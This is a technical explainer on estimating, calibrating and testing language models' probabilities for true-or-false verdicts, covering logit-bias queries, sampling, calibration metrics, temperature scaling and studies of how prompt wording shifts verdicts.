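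The noise is more serious for the log loss, −ln P, because it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Plaud and colleagues recommend drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 when using this loss. On BoolQ, where Qwen's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, this reduced the typical error for Qwen from about 1.15 to 0.26.

They tested the method on the four models above, all open-weight, from 2024, and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To emulate a restricted interface, they withheld the true logits from the method, though they could read them themselves. In 4,000 real biased queries, 1,000 per model, the output was always A or B and always matched the answer calculated from the logits.

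They then used the outputs for temperature scaling, which corrects over- or underconfidence by dividing all the log-odds by one fitted number. With one query per example, the correction gave on average more than 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities. Binary search needed five or six queries per example to do about as well.

For these larger experiments, they calculated the outputs from the known logits instead of querying the models again. That is reasonable given the perfect agreement, and it makes the statistical results convincing. But they didn't test a commercial service, where the provider decides whether to accept the bias and how to apply it.

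### Sampling, stated confidence and tournaments

Repeated sampling works on any interface that returns text. With n samples, the standard error of the share of "True" answers is

√(P(1 − P) / n)

which is 0.11 for 20 samples at P = 0.5. Halving it takes four times as many samples, so a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500.

Sampling is especially poor at measuring large margins. If P(True) is 0.99, all 20 samples will be "True" about 82% of the time, making the estimated log-odds infinite. But at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 out of 20 is also compatible with a P(True) as low as 0.86.

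If the interface accepts a logit bias, the user can get around this problem. At τ = 1, a bias of −5 on "True" brings a claim with m = 5 to an even split. The user can then estimate the claim's log-odds from twenty samples and add the 5 back, with a standard error of about 0.45. The method doesn't require greedy decoding, but the user needs a rough idea of m to choose the bias.

Sampling a reasoning model is expensive because OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning tokens as output, and a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. At 5,000 tokens per response, 20 samples would cost about $1 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 cents with GPT-6 Luna, at the standard output prices that OpenAI announced in September 2026.

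Asking the model to state its confidence takes only one call, but the number it gives is part of its written answer and may not match the probability at the answer position. When Plaud and colleagues asked for "True" or "False" with a percentage, Llama and Mistral gave no usable percentage in roughly 5% to 7% of cases.

They compared all these methods by how accurately each estimated a model's calibration error. The actual errors ranged from 0.060 to 0.346 across the eight combinations of four models and two question sets.

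| Method | Calls per question | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold query | 1 | 0.001 to 0.057 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.018 to 0.404 |
| Sampling | 1 | 0.030 to 0.371 |
| Sampling | 8 | 0.002 to 0.044 |
| Binary search | 4 | under 0.001 to 0.035 |
| Binary search | 8 | under 0.001 to 0.002 |

The threshold query was the most accurate single-call method in six of the eight combinations, and both exceptions involved Qwen. When nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, a single sample is already a good approximation. The threshold query is less suited to small datasets. According to Plaud and colleagues' error bounds, halving the error in its calibration estimate may take 32 times as many questions, compared with 8 times when the probabilities are visible.

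In a pairwise tournament, the model sees two claims at a time and picks the one more likely to be true, so the user doesn't have to ask it for probabilities. The user then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each claim a score s and sets the probability that claim i is picked over claim j to the sigmoid of s(i) − s(j).

These scores look like log-odds but have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A tournament therefore ranks claims but doesn't show which of them the model would call true, unless the log-odds of some claims are known.

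Comparing every pair among 100 claims takes 4,950 calls. A sorting algorithm needs fewer than 600 if the model's choices are consistent, which they may not be. Asking about each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first claim, doubles the number of calls. For most true-or-false questions, the threshold query or plain sampling gives more useful information for less money.

### Why identical requests return different numbers

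Even an interface that returns logprobs may give slightly different values for identical requests, usually because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

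A logit results from a vast number of such additions. Servers usually process several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order of the additions. A model's logits may therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not this variation, so a verdict with a tiny margin can still flip between runs.

The number format also limits how small a difference the logprobs can show. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. In the autocomplete example in OpenAI's 2023 guide, the gaps between the listed logprobs at each position are all multiples of 0.125, apart from tiny rounding differences. After "My least favorite TV show", the tokens "is" and "My" tie at exactly 49.25%. A sample logprob from Together AI, −0.39648438, matches −203/512 to the digits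 shown, a value bfloat16 can store exactly. Neither company states which format it used, but rounded logits are the most likely explanation for OpenAI's pattern.

A step of 0.125 is small for most purposes, but near a tie it changes P(True) from 0.50 to 0.53. If the logits move in steps of that size, continuing the threshold query's binary search beyond eight queries also gains little. The shared bias of 50 could make the steps larger. If a provider added it in bfloat16, a logit of 20 would become 70, where the steps are 0.5. Plaud and colleagues' perfect agreement suggests that their setup didn't have this problem, but on an unfamiliar service a smaller shared bias is safer, provided the output is still always one of the two labels.

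Anyone measuring small effects should first send the same request ten or twenty times and record how much the log-odds vary. If they vary by 0.2 with no change to the input, a rewording that appears to shift them by 0.1 in a single comparison may have had no effect.

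## Testing whether the probability matches how often the model is right

P(True) describes only the model's output. To test whether it matches how often the model is right, evaluators need to run the model on claims with known answers and compare the probabilities with the outcomes. The model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that about 90% of claims given a P(True) of 0.9 are true. It discriminates well if it gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Some models do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

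### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Imagine a model that judges 400 claims and only ever produces four values of P(True):

| P(True) | Claims | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9 |

Its verdicts are right 86% of the time, but it gives them an average probability of 97%, so it is overconfident.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures this in one number. The user sorts the claims into bins by P(True) and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of claims that are true:

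ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |share true in b − average P(True) in b|

Here n(b) is the number of claims in bin b, n is the total, and the sum runs over all bins. With one bin per row, the gaps are 0.08, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.08, so the ECE is 0.11. Some researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. This gives 0.114 here.

The Brier score skips the bins and works on single claims:

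Brier = (1/n) Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

where p(i) is the P(True) of claim i and y(i) is its outcome, 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a model that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The imaginary model scores 0.131. Because the Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, it can't show which of the two is at fault.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the scale used earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The example has 200 true and 200 false claims, which make 40,000 pairs. The true claim has the higher P(True) in 33,042 pairs and the two are tied in 4,716, so the AUROC is (33,042 + 4,716 / 2) / 40,000 = 0.885. The model ranks the claims well even though its probabilities are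 too extreme.

A second AUROC for true-or-false answers ranks verdicts by their own probability and compares right verdicts with wrong ones, rather than true claims with false ones. It can be very different from the first. Of the imaginary model's 344 right verdicts, 182 had a probability of 0.99 and 162 had 0.95. Of its 56 wrong verdicts, 18 had 0.99 and 38 had 0.95. The second AUROC is therefore only 0.60. The model is good at telling true claims from false ones, but a verdict's probability is a weak guide to whether that verdict is wrong. Someone deciding which verdicts to check by hand needs the second AUROC.

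A model can have a low calibration error even if its probabilities don't help identify wrong answers. Matta and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns every answer the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy, and so has a calibration error of zero. They also point out that a model that is well calibrated on a whole dataset may be poorly calibrated on part of it, such as one topic.

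Binning can hide calibration errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1 holds 100 claims at 0.91, all of them true, and 100 claims at 0.99, of which 90 are true. The average probability and the share of true claims are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Small samples can instead make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. With ten claims in a bin around 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. With 100 claims, the gap shrinks to about 0.03.

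### The first tests of P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, listed "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ended with "The proposed answer is:". They read P(True) from the probabilities of the two labels.

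The first test used answers written by people. It took multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks, and used each one twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Calibration and accuracy both improved with model size.

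The format of the question strongly affected accuracy and calibration. Both fell when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and adding examples to the prompt didn't fix this. Asking the model to judge one proposed answer at a time avoided the problem.

Next, the models judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and a test of predicting a passage's last word. This is harder because a model already finds its own answers plausible. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 without examples in the prompt, but became reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. The examples mainly corrected the size of the probabilities and did less to improve the AUROC. Models of every size were also better at telling right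 answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement of short answers, but helped less with code and maths solutions. Overall, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than the average answer, and this advantage grew with model size.

The Brier score did not show such progress on programming tasks. The smallest models' programs were almost always wrong, which makes a good score easy to get. A model that is wrong 99% of the time can score 0.01 by giving every answer a P(True) of 0.01. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right.

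Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. This prediction is different from P(True), but it shows that probabilities can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. After training only on trivia, the largest model's predictions for arithmetic questions had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other kinds of task to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. The model trained only on trivia already ranked arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were often far off, and mostly too low.

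### What changed with instruction-tuned models

These results came mostly from base models. In a brief extra experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration looked very poor in versions that Anthropic had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training. According to Matta and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report also found that RLHF worsened calibration.

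More recent figures for true-or-false questions come from Plaud and colleagues, who read the probabilities of four instruction-tuned models directly to check their one-bit query method. The calibration errors were:

| Model | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.218 | 0.131 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.265 | 0.145 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.346 | 0.194 |

All four models did worse on BoolQ than on MMLU, and their order is the same in both columns. Comparing scores between the columns is harder because Plaud and colleagues turned each MMLU question into four claims, one per option, so three quarters of the claims were false. A model could reach a calibration error of zero by giving every claim a P(True) of 0.25, without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

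Qwen's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so its calibration error is roughly the share of its verdicts that are wrong, which would be about a third on BoolQ. Part of Mistral's error may come from its bias toward one answer letter, which shifts each probability up or down even when the letters are assigned at random. The prompts also contained no examples, though examples had helped Kadavath and colleagues' models.

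Matta and colleagues' reasoning model did worse still, with a calibration error of 0.700. They also checked whether its P(True) values were consistent with each other. For each question, they took 16 sampled answers, grouped those with the same meaning and added up the P(True) of the different groups. Since only one answer can be right, the total should be 1. It was off by 4.1 on average. The total can't be negative, so most of that gap must come from totals far above 1, which means the model often rated several incompatible answers as likely to be true.

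RLHF does not fully explain these calibration problems. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a Nemotron version that had received further RLHF, using agreement among sampled answers as the measure of confidence. The calibration error fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, while the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, about chance level. The figures are rough because they used only 200 questions, but they show that calibration can improve while AUROC gets worse.

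### Temperature scaling

If a model ranks claims well but is overconfident, temperature scaling may be enough to correct it. The corrected probability is

P_T(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

T works like the temperature in sampling, but the user applies it to recorded probabilities after the model has answered. Values of T above 1 move P(True) closer to 0.5. For example, a P(True) of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of m = 2.94. Setting T = 2 halves the log-odds to 1.47, which lowers P(True) to 0.81.

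The user needs a set of labelled claims to choose T. The standard choice is the value that gives the corrected probabilities the lowest average log loss on those claims. The user should then check that value on different claims, since it will tend to look better on the claims used to fit it.

Setting T = 2 in the example with 400 claims turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.95 into 0.81, almost exactly the observed shares. The ECE drops from 0.11 to 0.002 and the Brier score from 0.131 to 0.118. The AUROC stays at 0.885 and the accuracy at 86%.

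Temperature scaling can lower the confidence of a verdict, but it can't change the verdict. T is positive, so m / T has the same sign as m, and each claim's P(True) stays on the same side of 0.5. Dividing by T also keeps the claims in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models on three separate evaluations. At that setting, a P(True) of 0.99 becomes 0.86. They warned, however, that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

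One such distortion is a general lean towards "True". Suppose only 30% of the claims that a model gives a probability of 0.9 are true. Raising T can bring 0.9 down towards 0.5 but never past it, so a gap of at least 0.2 remains. Closing that gap would also require adding a constant to the log-odds, which can change verdicts. A single T also fails when a model is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another, because the value that helps with the first makes the second worse. When P(True) barely separates right from wrong answers, as with Matta and colleagues' reasoning model, it remains nearly useless for choosing which answers to trust even after its scale is corrected.

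### The same answers in a different prompt

Calibration error depends on both the model and the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) showed how much the prompt contributes by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the text before them. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 questions.

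Each model first gave a short answer and stated the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then had the model process the same answer again in different contexts and computed a token score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. One context had only the question and the word "Answer:" before the answer, while another had the full original prompt, including the request for a probability.

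| Text before the answer | Average token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is nearly identical in the two rows, but for opposite reasons. The average token score was lower than the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the question alone, and higher in all 20 with the original prompt. Changing the context raised the ECE in some combinations and lowered it in others, by an average of 0.287. The original prompt usually gave better calibration when accuracy was above 50%, but never when accuracy was lower.

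The rise in AUROC is more informative because it occurred in all 20 combinations and no temperature scaling could produce it. The context changed the order of the answers' scores as well as their size. Most of the rise came from the instruction to give just a short guess, which didn't mention confidence. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the start of the model's reply changed the AUROC only from 0.568 to 0.549, and then adding the instruction raised it to about 0.72.

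Kim and Kang scored free-text answers, so the effect on a one-word verdict may be smaller. They also ran a multiple-choice version, closer to a true-or-false question, in which the models replied with a letter. Changing the context in this version moved the ECE by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5 9B, one of the newest, it moved by 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other. The AUROC moved by 0.043 on average. The simpler prompt already asked for a letter only, so the two contexts were more alike than in the free-text version.

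The main effect also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models. None of the tests had the model reason before answering, and none used a closed commercial model.

Kim and Kang found that a calibration correction from one context did not carry over to another, so a correction to P(True) applies only to the prompt in which it was fitted. The same is true of a cut-off such as "send everything below 0.8 to a human". If the wording of the prompt changes, the labelled claims have to go through the model again.

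### Token probability against stated confidence

Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or a model's stated confidence is the better guide. According to Kim and Kang's review, Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence.

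Some of this disagreement probably comes from how each team took its measurements. Kim and Kang's experiment kept the stated confidence fixed and changed only the context in which the token score was read. This reversed which of the two was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. It also reversed which had the higher AUROC in 8, counting only reversals too large to be plausible as noise. When the token score was read after the question alone, stricter grading that accepted only exact matches also changed the difference between the two calibration errors by 0.181.

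The AUROCs from the recent comparisons are easier to judge side by side:

| Comparison | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang, question alone | 0.702 | 0.568 |
| Kim and Kang, original prompt | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Matta and colleagues, Qwen reasoning model | 0.559 | 0.596 |

Token probabilities also did better than stated confidence in Kumaran's multiple-choice tests of four non-reasoning models. Stated confidence did better only in the first row, where the token score comes from a context in which the model didn't write the answer. That context puts the token score at a disadvantage, and anyone reading logprobs at the answer position gets them from the original prompt. With the original prompt, stated confidence was also worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.433 against 0.308 for token probabilities. For Matta and colleagues' reasoning model, stated confidence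 had a calibration error of 0.778, somewhat worse than P(True).

However, stated confidence is more than a rough report of the token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and had it rate its confidence in each answer by choosing from a list of categories. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in these ratings, while the model's internal activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

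They then altered the activations to see which ones affected the rating. When they replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a question the model had been unsure about, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Changing the activations that produce the answer's first token did not lower it. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question separately from generating the answer, and before reaching the request for a rating.

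A model's stated confidence, though a separate evaluation of its answer, isn't necessarily better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the same experiments, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Combining the two measures might work better than using either alone if they rest on partly different information.

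Stated confidence is also harder to use with true-or-false questions, because the claim usually comes from someone other than the model. Kim and Kang tested this by inserting an answer and letting the model write only the probability. Correct answers received just 5.6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong answers that another model gave to the same question. In 22% of the pairs, the correct answer received less confidence than the wrong one, and in 46% the two received the same.

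The wording of an answer affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the dataset's main form of the answer 11.4 points more than the first listed alternative, though both were correct. The models were also slightly more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's.

These results show that asking the model for a number isn't yet a reliable way to get the probability of an event, though they don't refute Wagner and Abend's point that this differs from a token probability. Where the interface provides logprobs and the model answers without reasoning first, the token probability from the original prompt is the better default for ranking verdicts. Its AUROC is only 0.04 to 0.06 higher than that of stated confidence in most of these comparisons, so it is worth computing both on a few hundred labelled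 claims of the kind the model will judge.

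## Designing a test of how wording moves the verdict

Measuring P(True) with one prompt doesn't show how much of the result depends on that prompt's wording. A test of the wording has five steps:

1. Choose a claim, write the prompt in its usual form and record the log-odds m.
2. Write edited versions. Before running them, decide whether each edit should change the correct answer.
3. Run each version and record its shift, which is the new m minus the original m.
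4. Measure how much m moves under neutral paraphrases of similar size, and how much it varies when the same prompt runs again.
5. If an edit moves m by more than that, remove or replace its words one at a time to find the one responsible.

### Shifts and flips

An edit flips a verdict only if it moves m past zero. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds m by 1.2. If m starts at 1, it falls to −0.2, P(True) drops from 0.73 to 0.45, and the verdict becomes "False". If m starts at 5, it falls to 3.8, P(True) drops from 0.993 to 0.978, and the verdict is still "True". Flip counts therefore depend heavily on how many claims started with m close to zero, and they miss large shifts in the log-odds of confident answers.

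Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave two Qwen3 models short professional biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words to turn a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Someone who looked only at changed answers might conclude that the model was almost unbiased.

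Yang and colleagues counted flips and also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. In their simulations, it reliably detected moderate effects that flip counts almost always missed. It still understates shifts in confident answers, because it is calculated from probabilities. The shift of −1.2 above gives a divergence about 19 times larger when m starts at 1 than when it starts at 5. For true-or-false questions, it is simpler to report the shift in log-odds together with the starting margin.

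### Edits that should and should not change the answer

The right size for a shift depends on what the edit does to the claim. Take the true claim "Kilimanjaro is taller than Mont Blanc":

| Edit | Correct answer | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "taller" with "higher" | Still True | No shift |
| Replace "taller" with "shorter" | Now False | m changes sign |
| Delete "than Mont Blanc" | Unclear | The model says that something is missing |
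| Replace "taller" with "more prominent" | Depends on the meaning of "prominent" | Hard to say |

It is important to decide which edits change the meaning before running them, because seeing a large shift makes it tempting to conclude that the edit changed the meaning.

A test also needs some edits that should reverse the answer, because a model that ignored the wording would look stable under edits that should leave the answer unchanged. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) found signs of this in six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They replaced words that determined the task in 50 programming problems, such as "max" with "min". About 46% of the resulting programs still passed the tests for the original problem, so the models had apparently solved the familiar version. When Ismailov and Asanova instead deleted a tenth of the remaining text in each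 of up to ten rounds, about 85% of the programs passed.

Their measure is rough because it counts every program that failed the original tests as a response to the edit, even though some may have just been broken. The problems also came from a popular website, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. A model may likewise recognise the usual version of a well-known factual claim and miss the changed word.

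### Comparing an edit with neutral paraphrases

Every edit changes the text as well as the meaning, and a model may react to either. Yang and colleagues tested this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the gender and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence. The difference was well within chance, so the gender-swap figure alone would have been misleading evidence of bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

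The paraphrases need to change about as much text as the edit does. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing an edit that rewrites half of a prompt with a paraphrase that replaces two words would therefore exaggerate the edit's effect.

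When Yang and colleagues used paraphrases of matching size as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests on medical decisions showed a significant effect. All five involved more expressive language, such as added exclamations, in the smaller of two Llama models. When they used a single irrelevant sentence as the baseline instead, changes of style had many more significant effects, probably because that sentence changed much less text.

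Repeating the original prompt measures run-to-run noise but can't replace the paraphrases. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was no larger than a paraphrase's.

For a single claim, the user can test an edit by ranking its shift among the shifts from paraphrases. Suppose 19 paraphrases produce shifts between −0.6 and 0.5, and the edit produces −1.2. If the edit were no different from another paraphrase, its shift would be the most negative of the 20 one time in 20. This result applies only to that claim. To find out what the edit does in general, the user needs many claims, with at least one paraphrase of each, to test whether the edit's shifts differ on average from the paraphrases' shifts. If the edit should push every claim in the same direction, it helps to average the signed shifts,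 because the random effects of rewording then tend to cancel.

Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect an effect when there was one. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked "Is this patient male?", and the answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger. Making the patient a year older had almost no detectable effect on the answer. Any wording test would benefit from including one edit that should change the answer and another that should leave it unchanged.

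A baseline of paraphrases can be too strict. No paraphrase preserves meaning perfectly, and any change in meaning makes the baseline shifts larger, so a real effect must be larger to stand out. Most of the medical tests also used only 100 patient descriptions, which makes small effects easy to miss. An edit may therefore still have an effect even if its shift isn't significantly larger than a paraphrase's. But even a sizeable shift needs to be compared with the baseline. In a set of 70 decision scenarios, changing a person's race, gender or age shifted the log-odds by as much as 1.0, but none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase.

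### Finding the word responsible

If an edit changes several words, testing each one separately shows how much it contributes. These numbers are invented:

| Question | m | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Is this claim true or false? | 1.0 | |
| Is this popular claim true or false? | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Is this claim actually true or false? | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Is this popular claim actually true or false? | −0.2 | −1.2 |

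"Actually" accounts for most of the shift. Neither word flips the verdict alone, so recording only verdicts would not reveal either word's effect. The separate shifts add up to −1.1, and the remaining −0.1 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both words are present.

The same approach works on a prompt that has no edited version. The user deletes one word at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, and ranks the words by the shift each deletion causes. A 20-word prompt needs 20 extra runs. Deletion can leave a sentence ungrammatical, which may itself move m, so replacing the top few words with neutral ones is a useful second check. If deleting and replacing a word both cause a large shift, the word itself is the likely cause. Deleting "not" or a name usually changes the claim, so those results belong with the edits that should change the answer.

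Deleting one word at a time can miss the influence of words with similar effects. If a prompt contains both "actually" and "really", deleting one may change little because the other is still there. Testing every pair in a 20-word prompt would take 190 runs, so it makes sense to test only pairs whose effects plausibly overlap.

Ismailov and Asanova used a replacement of this kind to find out why their models kept solving the original problem. Each prompt gave a descriptive name for the function the model had to write. Replacing it with the neutral name "solved" lowered the share of programs that passed the original tests by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the type of edit. The models had evidently been recognizing the familiar problem from the function's name.

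### Crossed designs

Some features of a prompt can't be deleted, because the answer options have to appear in some order and under some label. The solution is to run the prompt both ways. Suppose the log-odds are 1.4 when "True" comes first in the list of options and −0.6 when it comes last. The content effect, which is what remains after the order cancels out, is half the sum:

(1.4 + (−0.6)) / 2 = 0.4

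The position effect is half the difference:

(1.4 − (−0.6)) / 2 = 1.0

Listing "True" first therefore adds 1.0 to the log-odds, and listing it last subtracts 1.0. The position effect is larger than the content effect, so the order of the options determines the verdict.

The 0.4 may still include a general preference for saying that things are true. To find out, the user can reverse the question's polarity, asking whether the claim is false instead of whether it is true. The two questions should give opposite answers, so over "yes" and "no" alone,

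P(yes, it is true) + P(yes, it is false) = 1

Suppose the log-odds of "yes" average 0.4 when the model is asked whether the claim is true and 0.8 when it is asked whether the claim is false. The probabilities of "yes" are 0.60 and 0.69, which add up to 1.29. Reversing the sign of the second log-odds gives −0.8 as the log-odds that the claim is true. The content effect is (0.4 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.2, and the pull towards "yes" is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. The model's judgement leans slightly towards False, although the first question alone suggested True.

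When the model is confident, its probabilities of "yes" to the two questions can add up to almost 1 despite a pull towards "yes". With a content effect of 8 and a pull of 2, the log-odds of "yes" are 10 and −6, and the probabilities add up to 1.002. The log-odds add up to 4 instead of 0, so they are the better check. Probabilities that add up to well below 1 may be reasonable, since "no" is a sensible answer to both questions if a claim is neither true nor false.

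Labels such as A and B add a third feature to cross. The next table continues the example, with every entry showing the log-odds that the claim is true:

| Question | Place of the answer that means "true" | That answer is A | That answer is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | First | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Is it true? | Last | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Is it false? | First | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Is it false? | Last | −1.5 | −2.1 |

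The average of all eight numbers is the content effect, −0.2. Every other effect is half the difference between the averages of two groups of four. The A column averages 0.1 and the B column −0.5, so the pull towards A is 0.3. The same calculation gives 1.0 for position and 0.6 for answering "yes". Because each effect uses all eight runs, this design is more efficient than changing one feature at a time, and the pattern can also reveal interactions between features.

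The same idea applies to hints in the prompt. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* recommends testing each hint in both directions, for instance with a user who favours one option and then one who favours the other. Some significant effects in its experiments went against the hint. Someone who tested only one direction could easily mistake such an effect for a reaction to the extra text.

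### Huang's study of twenty moral dilemmas

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used crossed designs on a much larger scale. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, on twenty moral dilemmas. It used about 1.35 million calls between June and August 2026. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other follows the rule.

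Huang first measured each model's stance without relying on yes-or-no answers, by asking it to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The question had 24 versions, which differed in wording, scale and scale direction. The stance is the rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1. Estimates typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions. In the median configuration, run-to-run noise accounted for only about 10% of the variance between versions, so running one wording more often would have done little to remove the differences.

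The yes-or-no questions came in 12 matched pairs that differed in one word, such as "Do you approve ...?" and "Do you oppose ...?". Huang ran them with "yes" listed first and with "no" first, which separates the effect of position from the effect of the answer word. Because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict, a second set of questions used neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied which label meant which. This isolates what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative answer whatever its label or position.

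These are the results for three models with reasoning off. Effects range from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a pull towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

| Model | Total yes-or-no effect | Word | Position | Verdict, with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

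The total is how much the sum of the two "yes" probabilities differs from 1 when "yes" is listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that sum averaged only 0.09, so the model nearly always answered "no" both to approving and to opposing the same action. With neutral labels, it showed no clear preference for the negative verdict, so Huang attributes the effect to the word "no" and its place at the end of the list.

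GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual coherence check, but it had the largest verdict attachment in the study. The effect also appeared with other labels, including numbers and plus and minus signs, and at every reasoning setting. The near-zero total is still more relevant for someone who asks Luna only yes-or-no questions, but the hidden preference matters when the format changes to letters or numbers.

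The +0.42 also depends on how Huang reversed the question. In a follow-up on the same model, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero. The original figure may reflect the verbs "approve" and "oppose" as much as a general preference for affirming.

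A model could also answer "no" to both questions because it neither approves nor opposes. Huang gives three reasons to doubt this as the main explanation. The models nearly always chose a course when they could answer in their own words. The effect of the answer word fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". And two models whose stances were close to neutral on almost every dilemma had very different word effects, −0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.03 in GPT-5.4 mini.

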